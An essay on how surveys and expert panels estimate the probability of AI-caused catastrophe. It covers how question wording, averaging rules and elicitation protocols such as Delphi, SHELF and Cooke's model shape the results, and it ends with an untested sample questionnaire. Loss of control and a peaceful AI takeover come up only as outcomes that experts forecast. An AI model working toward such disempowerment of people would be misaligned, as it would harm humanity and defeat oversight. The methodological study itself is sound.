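Missing answers could matter more in the latest edition than in 2023. Of those who answered any version of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. If the 91 respondents who gave no answer had all given a lower probability, that share would have been 48%, and the median would have been below 10%. AI Impacts did a similar worst-case check on the 2023 results, and the median stayed at 5%. The doubling of the median since 2023 may also reflect a fairly small change of opinion. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few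 answers change. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants already gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question.

### How they read the question

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one question about how good or bad the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be, and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| The respondent gives the probability that... | Who answered | Median |
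|---|---|---|
| the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 97% of respondents | 5% |
| future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 people, about half | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same thing | About a quarter | 10% |
| future advances in AI cause the same thing "within the next 100 years" | About a quarter | 5% |

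Calling an outcome "extremely bad" is a value judgement. The phrase goes back to the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents gave a probability for each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and had to decide for themselves what besides extinction counted as "extremely bad". Two people who both expect AI systems to take over peacefully could put that outcome at opposite ends of the scale. The invented forecasters at 12% and 2% were separated by a difference of this kind.

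The other three questions are more factual, but the word "similarly" still requires respondents to judge which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction, but it sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other risks. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that some apparent contradictions between the answers would disappear if some people think severe disempowerment is good, but then noticed that one of the questions also had a time limit.

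People's values may have affected these answers, but this hasn't been shown. The median was 5% with both the "extremely bad" wording and the wording about extinction and disempowerment. The change in wording therefore didn't shift the median much, but people who count many outcomes as extremely bad could have offset people who count few.

In the third question, the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from advances in AI in general. This is strange, because the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and so many answers were 5% or 10% that a small difference between the groups could have doubled the median. Perhaps naming a specific danger also made it easier to imagine.

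### How much the wording matters

Wording changes what AI researchers say about timing. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they answered 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. In the latest edition of the survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

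*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the 2023 gap as an example of how framing affects expert surveys. But it describes the earlier milestone as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. That is easier to reach than the milestone the survey asked about, so the inconsistency looks smaller than it is.

The format of the answer may matter even more. In a 2023 study that AI Impacts discusses, respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, since a person who thinks in whole percentages would write 0% or 1% for a tiny risk. It also knows of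 only one study that found the effect. Both points are reasonable, but more studies are needed to confirm or dismiss a difference that large.

Some critics object to what the survey's extinction questions suggest to respondents, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. This result would make a very different headline from the answers to the extinction questions, but the two don't contradict each other, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

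Polls of the public have the same problem. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the questions, whom they ask and when. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. When Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was about 15% and the most common was about 1%. Part of the difference may come from the dates of the surveys and the 2100 deadline. But some people who say "somewhat likely" may also have a number like 15% in mind.

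Dreksler and colleagues add that "AI" is a varied and shifting concept. A respondent thinking of Siri and one thinking of a system that carries out research on its own are forecasting the effects of different things. If they give 1% and 20%, each may regard the other as foolish, even though they might agree if they knew which AI the question was about.

On some questions, an expert's answer depends directly on how much disagreement she expects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing expert panel which of several scenarios for AI progress would best match the world in 2030, and the panellists' own later opinions would decide the answer. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute first reported the result as the probability of the "rapid" scenario, then corrected this to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose that scenario. These are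 different quantities, because an expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid should still answer 25% if she expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

### Which number they report

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may mean that it is as likely as not, or that she has no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people asked for probabilities about other risks often say 50% when they mean they have no idea. People could plausibly do the same with AI. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he compares it to the toss of a coin. The comparison fits both meanings, because a coin has a known 50% chance of landing heads, but people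 also call something a toss-up when they can't tell what will happen.

Respondents who write 50% because they have no idea could raise a mean considerably. If a tenth of the respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey had done this, their answers would account for five of the 18.3 percentage points in the mean. Leaving them out would lower the mean to just under 15%.

A person may also report one figure while regarding several others as equally reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". He didn't say that 5% or 20% would be unreasonable. A survey would record 10% both for him and for someone who had worked through a detailed model and thought 5% was a mistake.

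People may also choose a figure for its effect on others. A researcher who wants governments to act may be reluctant to say 1%, while one who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms may be reluctant to say 10%. Some AI researchers do think about such effects. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why. Only 12 did, but two of them mentioned effects they expected the research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

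Those two stayed out of the survey, so their replies don't show that anyone who takes part adjusts a number. People may be more likely to adjust what they say in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, though this is one former employee's account. In a large survey, nobody learns which figure each respondent gave, so respondents have less reason to use their figures to show which side they are on. The effect remains only plausible for surveys of AI experts.

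### Whether they revise it

Delphi panels let experts change their numbers. A panellist who gives 3% and learns that another gives 30% has little reason to change her number if she thinks he is mistaken or the question is subjective, but she should change it if she suspects he has noticed something she missed.

Experiments on topics other than AI risk show that people generally give too little weight to one another's estimates. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, had participants answer factual questions, showed them somebody else's answers and let them revise. Participants used the advice, but gave their own first answers more weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger explain this by saying that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Varda Liberman, Julia Minson and colleagues (2012) found a similar tendency in pairs of people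 and attributed it to naive realism. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right, showing experts one another's reasons should help. If naive realism is the main cause, sharing reasons may not help much, because people can read an argument and conclude that its author is biased.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the method and found that panellists' answers tend to become more alike, and often more accurate, over the rounds. They warned that the answers may converge because people conform. One study they cite found that panellists with extreme views were more likely to drop out, which would make a panel look more united even if nobody had changed their mind.

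The clearest evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, where sceptics and concerned participants barely moved towards each other in eight weeks, though nobody measured whether they thought the question had a right answer. Saeri and colleagues took a panel through three Delphi rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when panel members named their top three concerns among the 24 risks, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Experts who understood each other perfectly could still choose differently, because which risks matter most is partly a question of values, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they failed to learn from one another.

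When the two sides see the disagreement differently, revision can also bias a panel's result towards the person who is less willing to revise. Suppose the panellist at 3% thinks her opponent is wrong and keeps her estimate. He thinks they could both be missing something and moves his estimate 30% of the way towards hers, from 30% to 21.9%. The average falls from 16.5% to about 12.5%, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

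It's less clear what people do when they think a question is subjective. They have no reason to change their estimates, but no strong reason to keep them either. A panellist who regards every probability of extinction as arbitrary might adopt the group's median to be agreeable. A panel of such people would converge quickly, and an organiser could mistake this for growing consensus about the evidence.

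### Combining 20% and 0.12%

An analyst who has collected the estimates still has to decide what to do with them. Suppose she wants one number from 20% and 0.12%, the final medians of the concerned group and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. The arithmetic mean is 10.06%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

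- 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
- 0.12% corresponds to odds of 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012.
- The square root of their product is about 0.0173.
- Converting this back to a probability, 0.0173/1.0173, gives about 1.7%.

The two rules give results that differ by a factor of six, and each suits a different view of the disagreement. The arithmetic mean suits an analyst who thinks that one group has the right probability and the other is in error, but can't tell which. She then has a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.12% risk, for an overall risk of 10.06%. The sceptics' exact figure hardly matters here, because the mean would still be about 10% if they had said 0.012%.

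The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both groups are reading the same evidence imperfectly and each is about as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold, because such errors tend to cancel in a geometric mean. The result depends heavily on the low figure. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the result would have been about 0.5%, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero whatever everybody else said. This is a serious problem for surveys in which people round small risks down.

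The geometric rule can also appeal to a permissivist who regards both groups as reasonable and wants a compromise between them, because the result doesn't depend on whether the groups update on shared evidence before or after the analyst combines their estimates. If everyone sees new evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the geometric rule gives about 3.4% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 16.8% if the groups update first and 18.3% if the analyst combines first, and it's hard to see why the order should matter.

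Neither rule is right when experts have separate evidence. In the earlier example, if both reports had been alarming, Dana and Eli would each have raised their estimate from 10% to 25%, and any average of their estimates would be 25%. But two independent alarming reports together justify 50%, and averaging gives the same result as if both experts had read the same report.

Neither rule makes sense if people have answered different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent figures from people who have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Irving gave 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of 10%, 50% and 70% is about 43%, but that number doesn't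 apply to any particular event or period.

Differences in values cause the same problem. If one person counts a peaceful handover to AI as a catastrophe and another doesn't, averaging their numbers in effect counts it as half a catastrophe, which neither of them believes. The analyst can combine their forecasts of the handover itself, but she can't find out how bad it would be by taking an average.

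Analysts of real surveys must make further choices, such as whether to report the median or the mean. For the most general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to summarise forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, analysts must fit a probability curve to the few points each respondent provides and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so the published date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

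### Should anyone combine experts at all?

The mathematical case for combining is strong as far as it goes. Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, the arithmetic mean always does at least as well as the average score of the people who went into it. If there is no catastrophe, forecasts of 20% and 0.12% score about 0.020 on average, while 10.06% scores 0.010. If there is one, the figures are 0.819 and 0.809. So an analyst who can't tell which group is better does better, on average, to use the mean than to pick a group at random. (One of the two groups will still beat the mean, but she doesn't know which.)

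There is also a practical argument for combining experts' estimates. AI Impacts points out that governments act on guesses about the future whenever they decide how tightly to regulate a technology. A summary of many informed guesses is often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. If analysts refuse to combine the estimates, a minister may rely on the expert she liked best.

David Keith made the opposing case in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), a paper on climate policy. He argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If an organiser invites three concerned experts for every sceptic, the arithmetic mean of their 20% and 0.12% estimates rises to 15%, although nothing about AI has changed. Granger Morgan, who ran many expert elicitations on climate and energy, takes a similar position in *Use (and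 abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He accepts that combining judgments is sometimes sensible, but thinks analysts should explore what follows from each view separately when experts disagree about how the world works.

Keith and Morgan's caution seems to apply to AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final estimates didn't overlap. An average of 10.06% is higher than any sceptic's estimate, and 1.7% is lower than any concerned participant's, so presenting either number as a compromise would in effect favour one group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts about AI in general, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

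Whether the analyst needs a single number depends on the decision. Suppose a government would fund a safety programme if the risk of catastrophe were above 5%. The concerned group's estimate is above that threshold and the sceptics' is below it, so the decision depends on whether the analyst combines them into 10.06% or 1.7%. The government should know that this choice rests on a view about why the experts disagree. If the programme were cheap enough to be worth funding at any risk above 0.1%, both groups' estimates would justify it and the analyst wouldn't need to combine them.

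## How should surveys and expert panels be designed to allow for this?

An analyst who doesn't know why experts disagree can't sensibly choose between averages of 10% and 1.7%. The simplest remedy is to ask the experts why they disagree. Organisers already use several procedures, called protocols, to get careful estimates from panels, and could add questions about this to any of them. The protocols differ in how much discussion they allow and in what an organiser has to assume about the reasons for disagreement.

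The right design also depends on what the panel is for. Slides from the University of Bristol (2013) list three possible goals: a political compromise on a scientific issue, a census of scientists' views, and a consensus based on evidence. A government that wants to know how divided specialists are about AI needs a census, because a single agreed number would not show how much they disagree.

### Cooke's classical model

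In Roger Cooke's model, experts answer the questions the organiser cares about, along with test questions whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. The organiser scores her on how well her ranges fit the true values of the test questions and on how narrow they are, then multiplies the two scores to get her weight. Experts whose ranges fit too poorly get no weight. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

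*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used test questions about past changes in food prices and real questions about future ones. An organiser who uses the model assumes that each question has a correct answer, that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others, and that the test questions show which experts do.

The first two assumptions often hold. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts gave estimates that fit the true values so poorly that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. To check whether differences between experts were only noise, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95%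 of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if no expert were really better than another.

Cooke and his co-authors also set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted averages scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Earlier tests of the model were less convincing because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results. The newer test avoids that, but it still scores the results with the same formula that sets the weights, which may favour the model.

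They also found that, without weighting the experts, averaging their middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their full distributions and taking the middle of the result. So it helps to ask experts for a range even if the organiser wants only one number. This applies to questions such as how many people an AI-assisted cyberattack would affect, but is less relevant to yes-or-no questions, where the expert's answer is already a probability.

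The third assumption, that test questions identify the right experts, is the hardest to defend for AI catastrophe. Unlike future food prices, which closely resemble past ones, an AI system killing a large part of humanity has no close precedent. Test questions would have to cover something nearer, such as AI progress over the next two years, and the choice of subject could decide whose views count. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, test questions about AI alone would have favoured the experts, who were much more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were. Short-term accuracy, though, was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

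The weights can also change a lot depending on which test questions are used. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues tried every way of choosing 13 of the 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts got some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100%.

When experts are weighted by their answers to test questions, an expert can even lose all weight by misreading a question. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten test questions, and one of them received no weight. This expert's answers had differed from the others' mainly on four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and moved closer to theirs after a discussion. Without those four questions, the same expert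 would have had the largest weight, 45%. The expert may have understood the questions differently rather than judged poorly.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), by one of its developers, describes a workshop that goes roughly like this:

1. The experts read a dossier of evidence and practise giving probability judgements.
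2. They agree on an exact definition of the quantity they are estimating.
3. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a middle value and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.
4. A facilitator reveals the estimates and asks the experts to explain why they differ.
5. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion.

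Experts can agree on what the imaginary observer would conclude without giving up their own views. A sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned researcher at 20% might both accept that a rational outsider who had listened to them would settle on 3%. But this works only if they agree on what such an outsider would think. A permissivist could object that two impartial observers might hear the same discussion and rationally reach different figures. The group can express this with a wide distribution if it is estimating a quantity, but not if it is giving a single probability of catastrophe.

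As an alternative, Williams and colleagues mention that a group with two main hypotheses can split up and produce a separate distribution for each. This seems better suited to AI risk, where one distribution could start from "default-success" and the other from "default-failure".

SHELF also depends on choosing people who can work together. O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts who will listen to one another, and suggests that people with very firm opinions might submit their views in writing instead. That is sensible for a workshop, but on AI risk it could keep both Yampolskiy and LeCun out of the discussion. The remaining experts might then agree mainly because the people who disagreed most were absent.

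The facilitator has to keep confident speakers from dominating, bring in quieter ones and notice when people are repeating themselves. O'Hagan writes that this requires an experienced person, but according to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation should be able to do a competent job. O'Hagan's advice seems safer for groups that have argued for years.

When Williams and colleagues compared the methods on their ten test questions, SHELF did best on two of three measures of accuracy and Cooke's model did best on the third. This is weak evidence because only three experts took part. They also answered every question alone before discussing it, so part of SHELF's advantage may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

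O'Hagan concludes that nobody can say which protocol is best. A proper experiment would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later become known, but such answers are rare. His main example is a 2014 workshop on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035, so that group's accuracy will remain unknown for years.

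### IDEA and Delphi

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts study the question and privately give a first estimate, discuss their differences, and then privately estimate again. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce the overconfidence seen when an organiser asks for a 90% range.

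The discussion is for clarifying ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, and experts don't have to agree at the end. An organiser therefore assumes that some disagreement comes from misunderstanding or missing information, and that the rest can reasonably be averaged. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* describes the questions ecologists put to experts as "questions about facts". Averaging makes sense for such questions, but much less sense if the remaining disagreement is about values.

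Delphi panellists see one another's answers and reasons only in writing and without names. This protects junior experts from having to contradict senior ones, but makes it harder to follow up on an unclear argument. An organiser who treats the final round as the best one assumes that people revise because they have learned something, not just to conform.

### What happened when researchers used these protocols on AI

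In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to connect AI test results with a real danger. They described a criminal group that breaks into a large company's systems and tries to install malware. The group had a 25% chance of succeeding at the malware step without help from AI. Experts then estimated its chance with an AI system able to solve tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The five tasks ranged from one the fastest human team solved in seven minutes to one that took five and a half hours.

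Of twenty invited experts, eleven accepted and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. The researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining estimates put the criminals' chance at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40–65% with one that could solve the hardest tasks.

The upper range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions about what the puzzles showed. One group thought that an AI able to solve the hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could help with it. This is a disagreement about cause and effect, and an experiment that gives people AI help with realistic tasks could do much to settle it. If Murray and colleagues had published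 only the average, readers would not have known that such an experiment was needed.

The discussions may have increased the disagreement between the groups. On the fourth task, three experts in the first group gave initial estimates of 55%, 40% and 60%. After talking, they gave 60%, 55% and 60%. The two experts who answered in the other group went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. The gap between the group averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. An organiser who ran only one of these groups could easily have mistaken that group's agreement for a reliable answer.

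Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 24 AI risks shows the difference between disagreements about facts and about values. The researchers asked experts who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed. They saw disagreement about responsibility as largely about values, such as how much blame a company deserves for supplying computing power that somebody else misuses. The experts themselves might have classified some of their disagreements differently.

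### Choosing the questions

Organisers should describe the outcome without value words, such as "extremely bad" or "catastrophe", and say exactly what counts. Participants in Murray and colleagues' workshop asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had, and their estimates would have depended on the answers. Saeri and colleagues tested their harm scale beforehand by having six experts think aloud while using it, and changed some of the thresholds as a result. This takes time, but it is better than discovering after the survey that respondents answered different questions.

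Defining outcomes precisely can raise the total probability people assign if the organiser divides a broad outcome into many narrow ones. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. Those who saw a single category for fewer than 60 medals gave it an average probability of 7.7%. Those who saw it split in two gave the parts a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but the result fits older research showing that people spread probability too evenly over the options they are shown. A survey that lists ten ways for AI to kill people may therefore produce a higher total than one that asks about deaths from AI in general. Organisers can check for this by giving each version to half of the respondents.

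Forecasts and evaluations belong in separate questions. Respondents can first estimate how likely a peaceful handover to AI is, and then rate how good or bad it would be. The evaluations also need their own analysis, because no later event will show that a respondent was wrong to dislike a handover. Researchers can report what share of the panel holds each view instead of scoring the answers for accuracy. This makes the survey longer, and the separation won't be perfect, since people's hopes can still influence their forecasts.

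Conditional forecasts show what experts think the risk depends on. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates under business as usual and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5% in the first case and 12% in the second. But the researchers described the measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. The organiser also has to say whether experts should suppose that they learn a condition has come about or that someone deliberately brings it about. Strict regulation might be a bad sign if governments adopt it only after a disaster, even if adopting it now would make people safer.

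Experts can also forecast how they would react to future evidence, as in the search for cruxes. They would have to give at least two more numbers for each crux, and they may predict their own reactions badly.

Respondents need a way to say that they have no idea without writing 50%. Saeri and colleagues included "don't know" on their scales for vulnerability and responsibility. For AI catastrophe, it would be useful to distinguish "I don't know" from "nobody can give a meaningful probability", because only the second is a view about the question itself. Busy experts may choose these options to avoid thinking. Organisers can reduce the resulting loss of estimates by asking for a guess anyway and analysing those guesses separately.

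### Collecting and reporting the answers

SHELF, IDEA and Delphi all begin with private estimates because, in an open discussion, a junior researcher may defer to a famous one, and a group that wants to agree may become too confident. If the organiser keeps the first estimates, she can see who changed their estimate and by how much. Experts should also answer questions about the disagreement privately, since people judge one another by whether they say that both sides could be right. The first estimates will include misunderstandings, so it is still worth letting experts revise them.

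Organisers should show the full distribution of estimates beside any average. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and serious mistake. Averaging the probabilities avoids it but produces a distribution with two peaks. Williams and colleagues got distributions like this from their three specialists and thought it implausible that any one person would hold such a belief. But two peaks are useful to an organiser who wants to show a disagreement.

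If the experts form clusters, the report should give each cluster's estimates and main reasons. With only a dozen experts, apparent clusters can easily arise by chance. Organisers can guard against this by defining a cluster before they look at the answers. With so few experts, readers may also be able to guess who belongs to which cluster.

### A sample questionnaire

The following questionnaire is invented, and nobody has tested it. It concerns one claim:

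*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100, there will be a period of five years in which at least 10% of the people alive at its start die because of what AI systems do. Deaths count whether or not a person directed those systems.*

1. What is the probability that this will happen? If you can't give one, choose "I have no idea" or "nobody can give a meaningful probability", and then add a guess if you are willing to.
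2. Imagine an expert who is as well informed about AI as you are. If your figure is 5% or more, suppose she says 0.5%. If it is lower, suppose she says 30%. What is the main reason for the difference?
   - One of us has made a mistake. (Is it probably her, probably you, or can't you tell?)
   - We have seen different evidence.
   - We have similar evidence, and both figures are reasonable.
   - We understand the claim differently.
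   - We have different values, and they have affected our figures.
   - Something else, or I don't know.
3. What are the lowest and highest figures that would be reasonable for someone with your evidence?
4. What could you both learn by the end of 2030 that would bring your figures closest together? How likely are you to learn it? What would your figure be if you did, and if you didn't?
5. Suppose everyone agreed that the probability was 1%, and that delaying the most capable AI systems by ten years would halve it. Would you support the delay, and why?

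The second question includes the phrase "as well informed" because two people can know the same amount and still have seen different things. Respondents would pick only the main reason, since people tend to tick every explanation they see. Those who gave no figure would get a version about two other experts, one who estimates 0.5% and one who estimates 30%.

The third question is a check on the second. An expert might give 20% and say that 0.5% is also reasonable, but then name 10% to 30% as the reasonable range. The organiser would then need to ask which answer she meant. Answers to the fourth question can also be checked for consistency. If she says 20% overall and sees a 25% chance of learning something that would raise her figure to 50%, then to be consistent, her figure must fall to 10% if she doesn't learn it.

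### How the answers would change the analysis

| Main reason the experts give | What the analyst does next |
|---|---|
| A mistake | Asks each side to identify the faulty step and lets the other reply |
| Different evidence | Has the experts share it and estimate again before she averages anything |
| Both figures are reasonable | Reports both and checks whether the decision changes between them |
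| Different meanings | Rewrites the claim and discards the old estimates |
| Different values | Asks for the forecast again and analyses the values separately |

Experts may be wrong about why they disagree, so the analyst should test their explanations. If two experts say they disagree because they have different evidence, but remain just as far apart after sharing it, she needs another explanation.

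In an invented panel of ten, six members say 20% and four say 0.2%, so the median is 20% and the mean is about 12%. Three of the six say they may understand the claim differently from others, and they had in fact counted wars between countries competing to build AI. The organiser adds a sentence excluding such wars, and the three now say 2%. The median falls from 20% to 2% and the mean to about 6.7%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

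The panel now has three members at 20%, three at 2% and four at 0.2%. Suppose those at 20% think all three estimates are reasonable, while those at 0.2% think the others are mistaken. In another round of discussion, the first group might move towards the second only because it is more willing to compromise. An analyst who knows how each group sees the disagreement can ask the four sceptics to explain what they think the mistake is, and can report the estimates from both before and after the discussion.

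If an eleventh member chooses "I have no idea" and then guesses 50%, the analyst should leave the guess out of the mean and report that one member had no idea.

### Objections

The extra questions could change the estimates they are supposed to explain. O'Hagan asked participants on his courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and more than 2 million. On average, people who saw the larger number first gave higher probabilities for both. A question about an expert who gave 30% may influence respondents in the same way, so the organiser should lock each respondent's first estimate before showing that question. The organiser could also test whether the question affects later estimates by giving it to a random half of the panel before the second round and to the rest afterwards. With 20 experts, this test would detect only a large effect.

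The workload for experts is a more practical problem. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts had to give 200 numbers, in 50 sets of four, plus written reasons, for a single model of a ransomware attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes spreading the two rounds over a longer period so that experts can answer in their own time. People still drop out. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that few people know both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates.

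Asking four more questions about each of 24 risks would require at least 96 more answers. Asking them only about the two risks with the widest disagreement after the first round would require at least eight. The organiser would then miss disagreements between experts who gave similar numbers, such as Ben and Carl, who both said 2%, so she might add one risk on which the experts seem to agree.

Some researchers hope to reduce the burden by replacing experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines panels of models and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop doubted that the approach would work for the new and highly technical questions in AI risk. Models could help find ambiguous wording before a survey begins, but they can't show whether a particular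 group of experts thinks its opponents are mistaken.

The most serious objection is that experts might use the options as excuses. Someone who made a bad forecast could later say that the evidence allowed several reasonable views, or that she had understood the question differently. An organiser can limit this by recording the answers before anyone knows the outcome, and by scoring every forecast that can be scored, whatever reason the expert gave for disagreeing. One surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecaster. But if an expert gives ten unrelated events a 2% chance each and two of them happen, her excuse is much less believable, because she would do that badly less than 2% of the time if her figures were right.

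This check works only for forecasts that resolve while people can still learn from them. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% can defend that figure for the rest of her life. But the organiser can ask her what she expects to see by 2030 if she is right, and check her answer then.
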